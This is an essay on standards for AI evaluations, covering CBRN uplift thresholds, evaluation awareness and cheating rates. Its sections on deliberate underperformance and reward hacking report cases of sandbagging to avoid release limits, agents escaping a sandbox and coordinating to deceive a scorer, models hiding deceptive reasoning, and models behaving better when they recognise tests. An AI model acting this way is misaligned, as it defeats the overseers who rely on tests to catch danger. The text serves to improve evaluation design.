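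Evaluators should write down their definitions and thresholds before they see the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon did this for a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Amazon defined who counted as a non-expert, which attacks were in scope, what people could use without the model, and what counted as a material improvement. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological plans, although the model gave some expert-level instructions in all four areas. Under a rule based on the quality of the instructions, all four areas could have counted as a concern, so a developer that chose its rule after seeing the results could have picked the one that gave the conclusion it wanted.

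A standard can also require a trial to be large enough to detect the result that would change the verdict. If 5% of novices succeed without a model, an evaluator needs about 72 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Hong and colleagues had slightly more. Detecting a rise to 10% would take about 430 in each group. An auditor can check this calculation without judging how dangerous the model is, and could stop a developer from treating a small, inconclusive trial as proof of safety.

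Governments and developers would probably still set the trigger. In a 2024 statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, left each member free to make its own trade-offs between risks and benefits. One government might therefore act on a rise of 5 points and another only on a rise of 15. But if a developer had set its trigger at 15 points in advance, found a rise of 18 and released the model anyway, the standard could require the developer to publish its reasons.

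## Tests of behaviour when models may recognise the test

AI models can often recognise a test, and if they behave differently when they do, a propensity measured in the test may be a poor guide to how they behave in use. Most product standards assume that the product, such as a kettle, does not react to being tested. People do react, which is why hygiene inspectors visit restaurants unannounced.

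*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of products that reacted to tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and temporarily cut emissions. Some smartphones speed up during common benchmarks. People designed those products to mislead, but similar behaviour can arise without anyone designing it. In one experiment, researchers wanted to avoid simulated organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they checked for this during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly in every episode except the tests. A model can likewise behave better in tests than elsewhere without having desires or consciousness.

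Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell an evaluation from real use. A model is "sandbagging" when it deliberately underperforms on a test to hide what it can do.

### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. In a 2025 study that Li and colleagues built on, the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

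Awareness scores depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The models also rated real conversations as less test-like if a Claude model had written the AI's side. Evaluators would need to agree on both choices before comparing scores.

Models mention being tested less often when they aren't asked about it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as an evaluation in under 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. The rate can be much higher in tests of misbehaviour. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of such runs. These rates are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

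*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and changing behaviour because of it. The evidence that models change their behaviour is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed its remarks about being tested, and less often when they inserted such remarks. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

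Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, because a model may conclude that nothing it does in a simulation matters. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines a hacking evaluation in which the model attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. UK AISI advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning, partly because some models also do this in real use.

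### Underperforming on purpose

The clearest examples of deliberate underperformance are individual cases. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce one in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It planned some wrong answers to stay below the 50% threshold, then decided this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a more troubling case from Anthropic, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

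Such cases show that models can underperform on purpose, but not how often they do. A deliberate mistake can look just like a genuine one, and asking the model may not reveal which it is. The scores in *EvalDetectBench* also depend on models answering honestly when asked whether a transcript is a test, an assumption that Li and colleagues have not verified.

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. If a model solves a hard chemistry problem without cheating, it can solve that problem, whether or not it recognises the test. A capability test can therefore still show that a model is dangerous, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is safe.

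### What a cheating rate depends on

An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it satisfies the checks on a task without doing the task as intended. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sealed environment during a hacking benchmark and attacked Hugging Face. The agents had been exchanging messages about how to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

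In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One aim of the tracker is to help developers set common safety standards, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Before using such a rate as a pass mark, standards bodies would have to decide what counts as cheating, which scenarios to use, how realistic they should be and how to allow for models that recognise the test.

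#### What counts as cheating

Faisal reports that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, which some people would call carelessness.

Small changes to a test's instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game was a test of "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When the instructions defined ability as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it did not use the program in any of five attempts. Whether the first 20 attempts were cheating depends on whether a model's tools are part of its ability.

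Reported cheating rates also depend on whether evaluators count cheating as a share of all runs or only of successful ones. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of runs on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1% of the passes, or about 15% of all runs. Earlier audits of hacking tests had reported cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. A standard that set a 5% limit would need to specify which of these rates it applied to.

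Evaluators also need a reliable way to detect cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judged clear cases very well, but a definition of cheating has to settle the borderline ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes counts of cheating more reliable, although an agent might also find a loophole that nobody planted.

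#### Which scenarios

A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has an average cheating rate of only 4%. A standard might therefore need a limit for each scenario as well as for the average, as with the risks in the Chinese content test.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Simple measures to secure the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. A developer that could choose an easier or better-protected test could therefore meet a 5% limit on cheating without changing its model.

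A fixed set of scenarios would prevent this, but 25 may be too few. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. As with the Chinese refusal test, a model this close to the limit could pass or fail by luck.

#### Realism and recognition

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, but a model can still recognise a test if the situation looks artificial. A model that cheats in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and in 20% of all others would have a measured cheating rate of 10.5% if it recognised half of the test runs. A later version with the same habits that recognised 95% of them would score about 2% and meet a 5% limit, although both versions would cheat 20% of the time in real use if they never mistook it for a test.

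Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but recognised that it was being evaluated substantially more often, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The model may be more honest, or it may just behave more honestly when it recognises a test, and the two rates alone are not enough to tell which.

### Models that follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, which did not include safety training, and trained two copies of each version, one copy on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while the other set reversed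 these preferences. Both styles work equally well, so if the copies' styles followed the grader's preference, the belief about the grader was determining the choice.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. This trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The versions differed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

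The researchers then gave the model a choice with more at stake. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewarded | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The top row supports the conclusion that training made the model less honest, but an evaluator whose test obviously rewarded honesty might see only the bottom row and conclude the opposite. A model's good behaviour in a test may depend on what it infers the test rewards, and may stop when it infers that something else is rewarded or that nobody is checking.

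Training a model on the cases it fails may not solve this. Højmark and colleagues warn that the model may learn what graders reward in those cases without changing what it would do elsewhere. The results show that one model can produce very different rates on the same test, depending on a belief that the evaluator cannot see. They do not show how common this is in released models, which go through safety training.

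### Why more tests may not help

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to ask what a clean test record proves. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and releases it only if it never plants a security flaw. Customers then use it 10,000 times. A bad model gains from planting flaws in real use but not in tests.

| What the bad model does | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | What happens after release |
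|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws 1% of the time, whatever the situation | About 0.004% | About 100 flaws |
| Recognises every test | 100% | A flaw every time |
| Cannot tell tests from use, and chooses the rate that suits it best | About 37% | About 10 flaws |

If the bad model cannot tell tests from real use, testing catches it nearly two-thirds of the time, and the risk of being caught leads it to plant fewer flaws. If the model recognises every test, running more than one adds no benefit.

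The model may also avoid detection when only some real tasks contain clues that they are real. Suppose some of these tasks involve a live customer account, which no test could include. A model that planted flaws only when it saw such an account would have a clean test record, however many tests the company ran.

Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are simplified. The examples show what an evaluator must assume to treat a clean record as proof of safety, and the later findings on test recognition and graders make that assumption harder to take for granted. The numbers are not forecasts, because they assume a model that pursues a hidden goal consistently and competently, and few evaluators would claim to have shown that a current model does so.

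Some critics expect that developers will always be able to build tests that models cannot distinguish from real use, or to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues reply that both expectations are guesses about how future methods will perform on future models, and that researchers should develop the methods and find out. Other critics argue that testing will eventually fail for far more capable systems, so improving it creates false confidence. The paper leaves that question open.

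### The case against a pass mark for behaviour

Propensity tests fall outside the International Network's July guidance, and the argument that no standard can yet set a pass mark for them has three premises:

1. A pass mark is useful only if behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use.
2. Models can often recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do.
3. Nobody can yet measure that difference well enough to correct for it.

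Pass marks can be defended even if a test does not predict the exact rate of cheating, as long as it ranks models in the same order as in use. A buyer choosing between models that cheat in 1% and 60% of runs mainly needs to know which is worse. But the order of the two o3 versions reversed when their beliefs about the grader changed.

When a model may recognise a test, bad results are more useful than good ones. Under UK AISI's advice, a standard could set a "fail mark", such as cheating in more than 20% of runs, without treating a lower rate as approval. Cheating would matter even if the model might have cheated only because it recognised the test as harmless. Mythos 5 put real people at risk during a test, and a model that can mistake real use for a simulation could do so again. However, a developer could get below the fail mark by training a model that is better at recognising tests.

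#### Realistic settings

If models can recognise tests, the most direct response is to make the tests more realistic. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and workplace environments, and on difficult requests drawn from actual use. Evaluators can also use *EvalDetectBench* to find the tests that are easiest to recognise, and replace or improve those first.

It is unclear how long realistic tests will work. Kovařík and colleagues expect more capable AI to help people build them, but also to get better at telling those tests from reality. Realism can also be dangerous, because an agent with live internet access has fewer reasons to suspect a test but more ways to harm people outside it.

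Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings may be able to suppress its recognition of the test instead. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Unlike these researchers, an evaluator with an unfamiliar model would not know beforehand what difference to look for. Most outside evaluators also lack access to a model's internal workings.

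#### Evidence from deployment

Developers could check test results against behaviour in real use, but the public evidence is not good enough for this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, of which software labelled 217 as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions went well, so they cannot show how often agents misbehave.

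Developers have much better records but would need to check them carefully. Suppose agents cheat in 0.1% of a million sessions, and an automated monitor catches every case but wrongly flags 0.5% of honest sessions. The monitor would flag 1,000 real cases and about 5,000 false ones. People would have to review a sample to correct the estimated rate of cheating, and some customers would not want anyone to read their sessions.

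This evidence is also available only after release. It could still show whether a test had ranked earlier models correctly, which would be a reason to trust the test for the next model. That reason would be weaker if the next model were much better at recognising tests.

#### Reporting signs of awareness

A standard could also require evaluators to report signs that a model recognised the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tested whether models would sabotage safety research, reports how often models recognised the evaluation unprompted and how often they did so when asked. Readers can then judge how far to trust a low rate of sabotage, although they cannot work out what the rate would have been if the models had not recognised the test.

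Standards should not set a pass mark for test awareness. Kovařík and colleagues recount that when OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, the model learned to hide the reasoning and continued the behaviour. A limit on how often models mention tests could similarly teach them to stop mentioning tests they still recognise.

None of the three replies yet justifies treating a low cheating rate as proof that a model will behave well in use. The argument against pass marks therefore holds for now, but a standard can still specify terms, reports and procedures.

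### Requirements a standard could adopt now

A standards body could require evaluators who publish a propensity rate to:

- define the behaviour, the instructions the model received and what the rate is a share of
- report the rate and its margin of error for each scenario as well as the average
- have people check a sample of the automated grader's decisions
- report how often the model recognised the test, both unprompted and when asked, and how they measured this
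- count bad behaviour even if the model described the situation as a simulation
- describe how the test differed from real use, and avoid claiming that a low rate proves the model is safe.

Evaluators could do most of this with records they should already keep. To report unprompted recognition, they also need access to the model's reasoning in readable form. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends minimum standards for this because competition may push developers towards models that do not reason in readable text.

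A standard should also allow an evaluator to reach no verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recounts that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Under a standard that allowed only "pass" or "fail", that evaluator would have had to pass a model whose behaviour it could not vouch for or fail one that might have been safe. If "inconclusive" were a formal result, the developer could respond by paying for a more realistic test, giving the evaluator deeper access, or explaining publicly why it was releasing the model without a verdict.
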